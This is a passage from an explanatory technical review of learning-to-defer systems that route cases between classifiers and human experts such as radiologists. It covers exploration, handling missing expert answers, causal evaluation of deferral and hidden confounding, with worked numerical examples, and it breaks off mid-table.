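A radiologist in this position has less opportunity to become dependent on a machine's marks, but also sees far fewer easy images. Accuracy on those images might drop from 94% to 85% without anyone noticing, because the classifier handles them. If the classifier then broke down and the radiologist had to read all 800 easy images, 680 would be read correctly instead of 752. Skill on the hard images might improve if the radiologist used the time saved to read more of them and learned the true diagnoses afterwards.

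Aviation is a closer comparison, since an autopilot takes over the flying itself. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. But none of the colonoscopy studies measured what happens to doctors when a system removes part of their caseload, so the 6-point fall is not an estimate of the damage deferral would do.

### The feedback trap

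Unlike a loss of skill, a gain can go undetected because the rule never defers the cases on which the expert has improved. Suppose a hospital sees 100 images of a certain kind each week, and the classifier is 75% accurate on them. A radiologist new to this kind of image gets 60% right in an initial test, so the rule assigns all of them to the classifier. After 12 weeks of training, the radiologist reaches 90%, but the rule still uses the estimate of 60%. It therefore defers none of these images, and the estimate is never updated because there are no new readings. For as long as the system runs, the hospital gets 15 fewer correct diagnoses a week than it would if the radiologist read these images.

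The system can correct an overestimate of the radiologist's accuracy if the hospital obtains reference labels. If that accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the system would keep deferring, record the errors, and lower its estimate. A system that learns only from the cases it defers therefore tends to correct overestimates of the expert's skill but not underestimates.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to learn more about it. Suppose the system defers a random 10 of the 100 images each week and reviews its estimate every three weeks, using the 30 exploratory readings since the last review. The first review after the recovery would almost certainly show that the radiologist had become the better choice. The table gives the expected results over a year of 5,200 images.

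| Rule | Correct diagnoses in the year |
|---|---|
| Never asks again | 3,900 |
| Defers 10% at random and reviews every three weeks | about 4,440 |
| Knows the radiologist's accuracy at all times | 4,500 |

Exploration loses 18 correct diagnoses during the 12 weeks of training, and about 40 more while the system gathers evidence of the recovery. It gains about 540 compared with never asking the radiologist. These figures leave out a risk of about 4% at each early review that a radiologist with 60% accuracy looks better than the classifier by chance.

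The 18 lost diagnoses come from patients whom the hospital sent to the reader it believed to be worse. The hospital could avoid this harm by having the radiologist read the 10 images but still using the classifier's diagnosis. The readings would still take time, and the hospital would need reference labels to score them.

### Exploration when experts come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a method that keeps learning as cases arrive one at a time. For each case, the system receives a list of the available experts and either answers itself or defers to one of them. It gets only bandit feedback, meaning that it learns the result of the option it chose and nothing about the others. If it defers to one radiologist, it finds out whether that radiologist was right, but not whether a colleague would have been.

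The system gives every option a score, and usually picks the highest. To explore, it sometimes picks at random. If $K_t$ is the number of options for case $t$, counting each possible diagnosis and each available expert, it chooses option $a$ with probability

$$q_t(a)=(1-\gamma_t)\,\mathbb{1}[a=a_t^*]+\frac{\gamma_t}{K_t}$$

where $a_t^*$ is the option with the highest score and $\gamma_t$ is the exploration rate. In the main theorem, $\gamma_t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, so it is 10% at the 1,000th case.

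With two possible diagnoses and one radiologist, the system has three options, since it can give either diagnosis or defer to the radiologist. Around the 1,000th case, it would send the radiologist 3.3% of the images that it would otherwise diagnose itself. For another 3.3%, it would give the diagnosis that it rates as less likely. No hospital could accept this, though it may be harmless when sorting news articles.

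Because the system rarely tries options with low scores, it has to give their results more weight. It divides each observed result by the probability of having chosen that option, so a reading with a 1-in-30 chance of being requested counts 30 times. This makes the estimates right on average but noisy, and they get noisier as exploration becomes rarer.

A shrinking exploration rate suits experts whose skill stays the same, because there is less left to learn about them over time. It works poorly for an expert who improves late, because by then the system collects exploratory readings slowly. At 100 images a week, collecting 30 of these readings would take about nine weeks around the 1,000th image, but about 34 weeks after ten years.

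### What the guarantee compares against

The researchers measure success by regret, the system's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. That strategy may defer to experts, and the loss counts both errors and the cost of consulting them. Over $T$ cases, the expected regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on regret per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold.

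For the radiologist who recovers, the best fixed choice is to defer all year, which gives 4,320 correct diagnoses. Switching at the right moment gives 4,500, so a system could have no regret relative to the best fixed choice and still make 180 fewer correct diagnoses than it would by switching. The proof also assumes that one linear rule is the best choice on every case. This can hold for a changing expert only if the system's inputs reveal the change, as the date might if the hospital knew when the training would end.

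The paper also proves that regret can grow more slowly, like $\sqrt{T}$, but only under a condition that excludes useful experts. Here, a diagnosis's score is its probability of being correct, and an expert's score is 1 minus their expected cost. The condition requires one option to have nearly all of the total score. The diagnoses' scores already add up to 1, so even a perfect expert who costs nothing can have only half of the total. The condition can therefore be met only when one diagnosis is almost certain and every available expert is nearly always wrong or too expensive to consult. The researchers call this a theoretical low-noise case and do not claim that it occurs in their experiments.

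### Tests with drifting experts

The main experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two categories and guessed on the others. Their knowledge then drifted, so the expert who had known categories 1 and 2 ended up knowing 3 and 4. At first, each expert was available about 70% of the time, and this share also drifted at random.

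The system kept sending articles to experts who answered them well, and its accuracy rose while the experts changed, which shows that the method can follow gradual drift. However, the experiments used a different exploration rate and a different way of adjusting the step size from the version covered by the theorem. In the synthetic tests, the baseline picked at random among the available options, so it was much easier to beat than a deferral rule that developers retrain every month.

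Only one test used human answers, and its experts' skills did not change over time. The researchers divided crowd workers' labels for everyday images into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each was good at different classes. The method reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. But the gain required far more human work, since the reported deferral shares add up to about 95% of the images for the new method and 55% for the simpler rule. The new method still did better when the scoring included a small penalty for each consultation.

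### When a different expert takes over

The online method learns about each expert by trial and error, which is too slow if a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in for a week. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) instead train a rejector that can adapt to an expert it has not seen before. The newcomer answers a small set of cases with known diagnoses, for example by reading some old images before the shift. The rejector takes this context set as a second input, so the expert's term in the deferral rule becomes $P(m=y\mid x,e)$, the probability that this expert $e$ is right.

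The system trains on context sets from many experts and learns how an expert's answers on a few cases predict accuracy on others. This works because radiologists have had similar training, so a newcomer's pattern of successes resembles those the system learned from. Developers need answers from many experts, though *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces this need with synthetic labels.

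Tailor and colleagues tried two ways of using the set. One starts from a model of the average expert and trains it a little further on the newcomer's answers. The other leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a neural network to turn each answered case into a list of numbers, which it averages into a description of the expert. A variant gives more weight to cases that resemble the current one. This variant can detect that a radiologist who does badly overall reads overlapping shadows well, a strength that a plain average can hide.

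In a simulation, three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time on every kind of case. A rule built for the average expert treated them all alike, so it deferred too much to the worst and too little to the best. The adaptive rule never deferred to the worst expert, and it gave the best one all the cases where the classifier could only guess.

Tailor and colleagues ran image tests on traffic signs, everyday objects and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 to 140 cases. For evaluation, they replaced five of the ten simulated experts with new ones. The adaptive rule's advantage over the average-expert rule was largest when the experts had very different strengths, and it shrank as they became more alike. The simulated experts were perfect on a few classes and less reliable on the rest, so the tests don't show how well 50 readings describe a real radiologist. If a radiologist is about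 80% accurate, an estimate of that accuracy from 50 cases has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. If only ten of those cases are hard images, the standard error for that group is about 13 points.

When an expert had no context set (a sample of their past decisions), one version of the system answered nearly 99% of the cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, since the system has no information about the expert. But unless someone asks the expert to read some cases first, the system will rarely defer to them, and so will collect too few of their decisions to estimate their skill.

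An out-of-date set causes the same problem. If the radiologist who recovered from 60% to 90% answered the warm-up cases before the training, the rejector will keep treating the radiologist as a weak reader. Mixing old and new answers helps only partly. If half the answers come from before the recovery, the radiologist's accuracy on the set will average 75%, no better than the classifier in the earlier example. The answers are undated, so the network can't give recent ones more weight. Tailor and colleagues say the set should ideally be recent, and leave experts who change after training to future work.

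A hospital could replace the set with fairly little effort by asking every radiologist to read 50 archived images each quarter and discarding the old answers. This would not require retraining the rejector or put patients at risk. Radiologists may read differently when they know they are being tested, so the hospital would still have to check the results against deferred cases.

Fresh answers are not enough if the whole profession changes, because the method assumes that experts' skill on some images still predicts their skill on others as it did during training. After several years of deferral, radiologists might be well practised on hard images but out of practice on easy ones. A rejector trained on an earlier generation could then rate them as poor overall because of a few mistakes on easy warm-up images, and not defer the hard cases that they read best.

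## How can a deferral rule be learned when most cases have no expert answer?

The standard surrogate loss needs an expert answer for every training case. At one minute per image, a radiologist would take almost 1,700 hours to read 100,000 X-rays, so a hospital will have readings for only a small share of them. The harm this does depends on why the other readings are missing.

If the hospital draws 500 images at random and pays the radiologist to read them, those images will resemble the rest, and although the estimate of the radiologist's accuracy will be noisy, more readings will improve it. But if the hospital takes its readings from the records of a deferral system already in use, it has them only for images that the old rejector deferred. More of these records will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this selection bias.

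### Correcting for past routing

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past images, half taken in the X-ray department and half at the bedside with a portable machine. The radiologist gets 95% of the department images right and 65% of the bedside ones, or 80% overall. The old rejector sent the radiologist 10% of the department images and 90% of the bedside ones, chosen at random within each group.

| Images | Chance of being sent | Readings | Correct readings | Weight of each reading | Correct after weighting |
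|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 department | 10% | 50 | 47.5 | 10 | 475 |
| 500 bedside | 90% | 450 | 292.5 | 1.11 | 325 |
| All 1,000 | | 500 | 340 | | 800 |

The radiologist was right on 340 of the 500 images in the records, or 68%, which is 12 points too low. To correct this, the hospital divides each correct reading by the chance that the radiologist would see such an image:

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{read}}\frac{\mathbb{1}[m_i=y_i]}{\pi(x_i)}$$

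Here $n$ is the number of images, read or unread, and $\pi(x_i)$ is the chance that the old system sent image $i$ to the radiologist. Each department reading then counts as ten department images, and the estimate is 80%.

The error can change whether the rejector defers. Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of both groups. A rejector that treats all 1,000 images alike would compare that with the expert's uncorrected 68%, keep the images and get 750 diagnoses right. With the corrected figure of 80%, it would defer them and get 800 right. A rejector that can tell the groups apart doesn't need the weights, because the records give the right accuracy within each group. It would defer the department images, keep the bedside ones and get 850 right. Weighting matters most when the new rejector is too simple to separate the groups or lacks an input that the old one used.

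Neither approach works if the old rejector never deferred a department image. There would be no readings to weight, and a model of the radiologist's errors would have to extrapolate from the bedside images. Its estimate of the radiologist's accuracy might be 65% for all images, in which case the new rejector would keep the department images too, losing 100 correct diagnoses. Such gaps are normal because most rejectors apply a fixed threshold, which makes the chance of deferral either 0 or 1 for any given image.

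A very small chance of a department reading is enough in principle but gives poor estimates. With 50 department readings, the weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With a 1% chance, there would be only five such readings, each counted 100 times, and a standard error of about 5 points. Weighting also assumes that the recorded information explains who read which case and that somebody knows the right answers, so it cannot correct for hidden confounding or unobserved outcomes.

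### Predicting the expert's errors and filling the gaps

When the only problem is that expert answers are few, the simplest remedy is to predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes. Other researchers had collected about fifty crowd workers' answers for each test image, and Mozannar and Sontag used the answers for 5,000 of them. The 50,000 training images had none. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether the expert would err on an image, then used it to mark the expert "right" or "wrong" on each training image, which is the only information about the expert that their surrogate loss requires.

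The table compares this with two ways of using the same data. Accuracies are averages over ten random splits.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on the images it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing answers | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Train on the 50,000 without expert answers, then adjust on the 5,000 | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Train the classifier and the model of the expert separately | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

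Filling in the answers added only 0.3 points to the accuracy of the middle method, about as much as results varied between splits, and sent people an additional 9% of all the images. The crowd workers alone were right 95.2% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag did not compare these results with training on a full set of expert answers. They drew each expert answer at random from those that real people had given for the image, so the system was learning about an average annotator and had no individual's strengths to exploit.

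A yes-or-no prediction also discards information that the deferral rule needs. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of a certain kind of image and the classifier is right on 85%, so the classifier should handle these images. The best guess for each image is still that the radiologist will be right. If a model fills in that guess every time, the radiologist looks perfect, so the system defers all of these images and accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. This may be why the method that filled in answers had the lowest coverage of the three. Crowd workers were right on 91% of cats and 98% of horses, so "right" was the best guess for almost every image.

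Developers could avoid this by filling in the probability that the expert would have been right. The surrogate multiplies the deferral term by 1 if the expert was right and by 0 if not, but developers who estimate an 80% chance that the expert would have been right can multiply it by 0.8 instead. On average, this gives the same loss as a full set of real answers would, if the estimate is correct.

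### Semi-supervised models of the expert

In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues also fill in missing expert answers, but need far fewer real ones. They first train a network to classify all the images by their reference labels, because the network's internal description of an image should also help predict where people make mistakes. A small model then uses that description to predict whether the expert will be right.

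This small model also learns from the unread images, through semi-supervised learning. In one version, FixMatch, the model predicts whether the expert would be right about an unread image, using a slightly altered copy of it. If the model's confidence is high, that prediction becomes the label for training it on a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The technique assumes that the expert does equally well on images that the network represents as similar.

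Hemmer and colleagues tested this on two simulated experts and on a radiologist's real readings. The simulated experts sorted everyday images into 20 classes. With six answers per class, 120 in all, a system trained with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with expert answers for all 40,000 training images. The radiologist, who had the most readings in a public set of chest X-rays, had judged 2,350 images for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. With only two classes, six answers per class meant 12 readings. Three deferral methods trained on that many readings reached 98.8% to 99.1% of the accuracy they had with the full set of training answers.

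Deferral gains are often so small that losing 1% of the ideal rejector's accuracy matters. In the hospital where the ideal rejector gets 920 of 1,000 images right and the radiologist alone gets 912, 99% of 920 is about 911, which would erase the whole gain over the radiologist. In the experiments, however, the systems remained more accurate than both the radiologist and the classifier, even with four readings.

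The model probably learned little about this radiologist's particular weaknesses from 12 readings, because someone who is right 90% of the time makes only about one mistake in 12. The researchers graded the model's predictions with an F-score, which combines the share of its "right" predictions that were correct with the share of correct readings it found. The FixMatch version scored 92.6 with 12 readings and 92.0 with 500. Predicting "right" for every image would score about 92 for a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, so the model may have learned little beyond the fact that this radiologist is usually right. With the weaker simulated expert, where there was more to learn, the score rose from 84.1 with 120 answers to 87.0 with 5,000.

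Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether the artificial answers widened accuracy gaps between groups of patients, and found no systematic effect. The results for sex were mixed, but the average gap for age grew under all three deferral methods, by 2.6, 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points. A hospital should not dismiss that increase on the basis of one dataset.

### Choosing which cases the expert reads

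Both of those methods use a random sample of answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) studies how few answers are enough if developers can choose which cases the expert answers, an approach called active learning. Its example is a new hospital where the system queries each radiologist over a few rounds before it goes into use.

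The Disagreement on Disagreements algorithm keeps every hypothesis about where the expert errs that fits the expert's answers so far. It queries the expert only on cases where the remaining hypotheses disagree, then removes those that the answer contradicts. Once it has identified where the expert errs, it labels the other cases by whether the expert would get them right and trains the classifier and rejector on the completed data.

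Suppose a radiologist is right on every image sharper than some unknown level and wrong on every blurrier one. Asking about an image in the middle of the uncertain range halves that range, so seven questions locate the level to within 1%. With randomly chosen images, it would take on the order of 100. Charusaie and colleagues prove that the number of expert answers needed to keep the system's error at or below $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the cases are chosen this way, while their bound for random cases grows with $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$. Part of this difference arises because the result for chosen cases assumes that some pair of classifier and rejector makes no errors. Under that assumption, randomly chosen cases would also require fewer answers than the second formula suggests.

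A more serious obstacle is the algorithm's assumption that the expert is always right or always wrong on a given kind of image. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time will eventually misread an image of a kind they usually read correctly. The algorithm would permanently discard the best hypothesis because of that one mistake.

The only test of this algorithm used artificial data with one input, a number between 0 and 1, and a simulated person who was always right below 0.3 and always wrong above it, which fits the assumption exactly. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the algorithm needed fewer human answers than random selection to reach a similar error. The test shows that the method works as intended when its conditions hold, but not whether it works with real people.

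A more usable result in the same paper concerns training when expert answers are scarce. Joint training can learn only from cases that have expert answers, while staged learning can first train the classifier on every case with a reference label. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, staged learning was more accurate than joint training when most images had no expert answer. Training the joint system first on the images without expert answers narrowed the gap but did not close it when expert answers were few.

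Staged learning loses some accuracy because the classifier cannot specialise in what the expert does badly. Charusaie and colleagues prove that, for some combination of data and expert, this loss is at least $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the classifier's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns it can represent. A straight line separating points on a plane has a VC dimension of 3, so the loss can reach at least 25 percentage points. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 99, the bound is only 1 point. A hospital with a large network and a few hundred readings would therefore usually do better to train the classifier first.

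### Treating missing answers as unknown quantities

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro took a different approach in a 2025 conference paper on probabilistic learning to defer. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, they learn from incomplete expert answers with expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a model when some data are missing. It starts with a guess at the model, uses it to estimate the probability of each possible missing answer, refits the model as if those probabilities were data, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

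Suppose the radiologist has read four of ten images of one kind and got three right. If the method starts by guessing an accuracy of 50%, each of the six unread images counts as half a correct answer, so the new estimate is (3 + 3)/10, or 60%. In the next round, each unread image counts as 0.6, which raises the estimate to 66%. The estimate keeps rising and settles at 75%, the radiologist's accuracy on the four images read.

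The method can only help when the model connects cases, for instance by learning that radiologists who do well on one kind of image tend to do well on another. It creates no information about a single kind of image considered alone. It keeps each missing answer as a probability, which avoids the false certainty of filling in "right" or "wrong". If past routing caused the gaps, the model must also include whatever the old rejector used to choose cases. In the hospital's records, a model that ignored where the X-rays were taken would settle at 68%.

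Nguyen and colleagues build limits on each expert's workload into the same procedure, so it simultaneously learns what each expert is good at and how to divide the cases among them.

### A few answers from each member of a large team

Building a separate model for every expert takes a lot of work when a hospital has dozens of radiologists. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* trains one model for all of them. The model uses a small set of an expert's past answers to predict whether that expert would get a new image right, and it learns from unread images through FixMatch. Developers then use its predictions as synthetic answers for the whole training set to train the rejector of Tailor and colleagues, which can adapt to new experts.

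The tests used ten simulated experts, each always right on about 80% of the classes and always wrong on the rest. On CIFAR-10, with 100 real answers per expert, the best version of the system reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. On traffic-sign images, with 86 answers per expert, it reached 92.9%, compared with 74.8%. The researchers report that these results come close to those of a system trained on every expert's answer to every image. The results also held for experts whose answers were not used in training.

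The size of the gains depends partly on the classifier, which the researchers deliberately kept small so that it would make enough mistakes. The comparison with full answers is more informative, but the simulated experts suit the method unusually well. If an expert is always right or always wrong on a class, a prediction of "right" or "wrong" loses no information. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs a "clean" starting set, in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each kind of input, and warn that noise in that set can do disproportionate damage. A radiologist who gets 80% of the hard images right would introduce such noise. According to the paper, Nguyen and colleagues' method tolerates noisy answers better but needs more of them.

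The system also coped badly with weak experts:

| Classes out of ten that each expert knows | Change in accuracy compared with the classifier alone, two best versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6 and −0.9 points |
| 5 | +4.9 and +4.4 points |
| 8 | +12.7 and +12.9 points |

A rejector with correct estimates could not do worse than an equally good classifier working alone, because it could stop deferring. The losses with weak experts therefore mean that the system either overestimated the experts or had a worse classifier because it was trained alongside them. A hospital should test for this before relying on synthetic answers, and a few hundred images with both a reference label and a real expert's reading are enough to do so.

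### At most one question per training case

With several experts, developers can also collect fewer answers by not asking every expert about every case. Alves and colleagues' model of fraud analysts' errors needs only one analyst's answer per case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) decide during training whether to ask even one expert about a case.

For each training case, their algorithm picks one expert uniformly at random and then decides whether to ask that expert. It keeps a set of deferral rules that still fit the data. The more these rules differ in how they score the chosen expert on this case, the more likely the algorithm is to ask.

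The algorithm weights each answer the same way it weights the hospital's old records, but here the developers know the exact chance of asking for each answer because they set it themselves. That chance can even be zero when all the remaining rules give an expert the same score, because the expert's answer would not help choose between them.

DeSalvo and colleagues tested this on ten standard datasets and matched the accuracy of a method that asks every expert about every case. Their algorithm needed about 35% to 40% as many answers with two experts, and less than 30% with more. They call these figures reductions, but they must be the shares that remain. With two experts, asking only one about each case already halves the number of answers, so the reduction could not be as small as 40%.

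Much of the saving comes simply from asking at most one expert per case. On the dataset with 26 experts, any method with this limit uses at most 3.8% of the possible answers. With two experts, asking one at random about every case would use 50%, so choosing when to ask saves a further fifth to a third of the questions. The researchers did not test random asking, so it is unclear whether it would have been equally accurate.

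All the experts were simulated, each perfect on one class and guessing on the others. The theory also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. If some rule has no loss, the number of questions needed for $T$ training cases grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. If even the best rule makes mistakes, as a hospital should expect, the bound also includes a term proportional to $T$.

None of these experiments reproduced the records of an existing deferral system. Mozannar and Sontag split their images at random, Hemmer and colleagues drew theirs at random within each class, and the active methods selected cases for the expert to label. The results apply to a hospital that can commission new readings, but they are not evidence that filling in missing expert answers works when the old rejector decided which images the expert read.

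### What can an evaluation recover?

Missing answers also make it hard to tell whether a running system helps. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two possible outcomes, one if the expert answers and one if the model does, and the causal effect of deferring it is the difference between them. The effect is +1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the model would be, and 0 if both or neither would be.

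A developer can usually run the model on deferred cases as well, even though the system doesn't use its answer. Both outcomes are then known for every deferred case, and the average effect needs no statistical modelling:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{deferred}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_i=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[h_i=y_i]\Big)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of deferred cases. In the hospital that defers 200 hard images, the radiologist gets 160 right and the classifier would have got 120, so the effect is 20 percentage points. The system as a whole gains only 4 points over the classifier, because it defers only a fifth of the images. Researchers normally report the smaller figure. Palomba and colleagues argue that the larger one answers the question of what deferral does for the cases it touches. The two are easy to convert, since the gain for the whole system is always the effect multiplied by the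 share of deferred cases.

If the expert's answers come from the running system, the effect of deferring reflects the expert's accuracy under deferral, including any influence of the deferral notice, the display and the mix of cases. But the effect is measured relative to this particular classifier. If joint training had lowered the classifier's accuracy on the hard images from 60% to 50%, the effect would rise to 30 points without any patient being better off. A hospital deciding whether to adopt such a system should compare it with a classifier trained to handle every case.

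Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods and five datasets, four of them real. These had expert answers recorded in advance, so the experiments demonstrate the calculation but do not measure how people behave under deferral. On crowd workers' image labels, the effect was 1.9 points if people answered everything and 26.5 points if the system deferred only the tenth of cases best suited to them. Multiplying by the share deferred gives a gain for the whole system of 1.9 points in the first case and about 2.7 in the second, where people did a tenth of the work. On galaxy pictures, the model was better than the people, and deferring more than about 30% of cases lowered accuracy.

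The researchers also estimated the effect separately for men and women on a set of chest X-rays. For men, it reached 26.2 points when the system deferred a fifth of the images. For women, it was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that the system benefits men but not women. The evidence does not establish this, because an effect that is not significant may still be positive, and they report no test of the difference between the two groups.

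### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are missing too. Palomba and colleagues mention an external audit in which the system's owner declines to release the model's unused predictions. The auditor then has only the expert's answers above the deferral threshold and only the model's answers below it. Comparing the two averages would be misleading because the system deferred the harder cases.

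A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing cases near the threshold for deferral. The rejector scores each case and defers it if the score reaches the threshold. A case that just reaches the threshold should be almost identical to one that just misses it, apart from who answered. Suppose the model's accuracy approaches 74% as scores rise to the threshold, and the expert's approaches 82% as scores fall to it. Deferring a case at the threshold then raises its chance of a correct answer by 8 percentage points. To estimate this effect, the auditor fits a line to the results on each side, giving more weight to cases near the threshold, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

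The sign of this jump shows which way to move the threshold. If it is positive, the expert is still better than the model on borderline cases and the system should defer more of them; if it is negative, the system should defer fewer. The jump is zero at the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Deferral can still be useful there, because the expert may be far better than the model on cases well above the threshold.

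The design assumes that if the expert and the model each answered every case, the average accuracy of both would change smoothly around the threshold. Data can contradict this assumption but cannot prove it. Palomba and colleagues also assume that routing one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which may not hold for human experts. If the hospital defers more images after finding a jump of 8 points, the radiologist may read the additional images less accurately than the borderline ones in the audit.

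The other difficulty is having enough cases near the threshold. With 50 images close to it on each side and accuracies around 80%, the standard error of a simple difference in accuracy is already 8 points, and fitting lines makes it larger. On artificial data with a clear pattern, the method worked as expected. The jump was −36 points when the system deferred 80% of cases, close to zero where the system was most accurate, and +49 points when it deferred 40%. On the real datasets, most of the jumps were not significant, which Palomba and colleagues attribute partly to small test sets and partly to small differences between model and expert near the threshold.

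A hospital that controls its own system can learn more by deferring a few cases at random. Palomba and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Choe and others that estimates how accurate a model would have been on the cases it declined, provided that it declines with some randomness. They consider this assumption impractical for deferral systems. But exploration, which randomly sends the expert some cases the model would normally handle, loses little accuracy and can also reveal an expert's improvement. If the hospital sent the radiologist a random 5% of the 800 easy images, the radiologist would read 40 more images. The radiologist is right on 94% of such images and the classifier on 95%, so the expected loss is 0.4 correct diagnoses. Every easy image, including those far from the threshold, would have a known chance of reaching the radiologist, and the hospital could estimate the radiologist's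 accuracy on easy images to within about 4 points.

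## What if the expert knows things the model cannot see?

Weighting past readings corrects for an old rejector's choices only if the records explain those choices. The records seldom explain a doctor's choices, because the doctor also saw the patient. This private information can benefit a deferral system. Suppose that 60% of a group of patients with identical records have pneumonia. A model that sees only those records can do no better than diagnose pneumonia every time and be right 60% of the time, however much data it learns from. A doctor who listens to each patient's chest might be right 85% of the time.

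If developers have the doctor's diagnoses and later learn which patients had pneumonia, standard learning to defer estimates the doctor's accuracy at 85% and defers these patients to the doctor, without needing a record of what the doctor heard.

This works because a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the doctor concludes. A treatment decision is different, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared under the other choice. Even complete records therefore don't contain the right answer.

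### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have records that look the same. Half of them are severely ill, which doctors notice at the bedside but don't write down. The doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 450 patients, 60% survive | 50 patients, 80% survive | 500 patients, 62% survive |
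| Untreated | 50 patients, 30% survive | 450 patients, 90% survive | 500 patients, 84% survive |

Treatment doubles the survival of severely ill patients and slightly lowers that of mildly ill ones. In the records, it appears to lower survival from 84% to 62%, because the doctors mostly treated patients who were already in danger. A naive model therefore predicts that 84% of patients would survive if nobody were treated. Under the doctors, 73% survived, so the deferral rule assigns every patient to the model, which withholds treatment from all of them. Survival is then 60%, which means 130 more deaths than under the doctors.

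Severity is a hidden confounder here because it influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes but is missing from the data. Without severity data, the model's best policy is to treat everyone, which would reach only 70%. Only the forecast for the model is wrong, since the doctors' 73% is the share of patients who survived.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Another hospital could have identical records if its doctors tossed a coin for each patient and the treatment was harmful. There, treating nobody would give 84% survival, and deferring to the doctors would lower survival by 11 percentage points. We can tell the two hospitals apart only if we know how their doctors chose. Palomba and colleagues can calculate the effect of deferral because they know the right answer for each deferred case, which neither hospital knows.

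### When one decision hides the outcome

In the treatment example, both decisions lead to a recordable outcome. Often only one does, which is the selective labels problem that Leitão and colleagues described for declined purchases. Courts have it too, because they never learn whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. Lakkaraju and others named the problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and others studied it in bail decisions in 2018. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that existing machine-learning methods for such data assume that the recorded information explains the past decisions. That assumption fails when a judge acted on something they noticed in the courtroom that was not recorded.

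Both groups of researchers used differences between judges to get around the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to two judges, and one releases 90 of every 100 defendants while the other releases 80. An algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 releases to detain. Researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare that group with the 80 the strict judge released. The algorithm gets some help because the lenient judge has already detained ten defendants, perhaps for reasons that aren't in any file. The comparison also can't show how people whom every judge detains would behave if released.

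Some kinds of case commonly have no recorded outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome. Cases that experts find easy to reject never get one, so nobody can check the accuracy of either human or machine on them. In simulations modelled on a child-welfare hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) hid the outcome of every report that a worker had screened out. All the methods that learned from outcomes got worse, especially a baseline named after Madras.

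*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the judge saw more than the algorithm, researchers can establish only a range for the algorithm's performance, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. An exact figure requires that the recorded information explain who was selected and that every kind of case have a real chance of selection.

### Limiting how much hidden factors can matter

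To get a range that is narrow enough to use, developers have to assume a limit on hidden confounding. Most work on deferral uses the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. Write $e(x)$ for the share of patients with record $x$ who got the treatment, and $e(x,u)$ for the share among those who also have the hidden characteristic $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac1\Lambda\;\leq\;\frac{e(x,u)}{1-e(x,u)}\Big/\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}\;\leq\;\Lambda$$

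The hidden characteristic can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most $\Lambda$, so a value of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example, half of all patients got the treatment, so the overall odds were 1. The odds were 9 for severe cases and 1/9 for mild ones, so the true $\Lambda$ is 9.

The assumption limits how many patients each recorded outcome can stand for. With $\Lambda=9$, an untreated patient had between a 10% and a 90% chance of going untreated, and so stands for between 10 patients (at 10%) and 1.1 (at 90%). To find the lowest survival consistent with the records if nobody gets the treatment, developers give the 420 untreated survivors the smallest weight, so they stand for 467 patients. The 80 who died must then stand for the other 533, so survival could be as low as 46.7%.

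The table gives the full ranges for several assumed values. The true figures are 70% if everyone gets the treatment and 60% if nobody does.

| Assumed $\Lambda$ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated | Option with the best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
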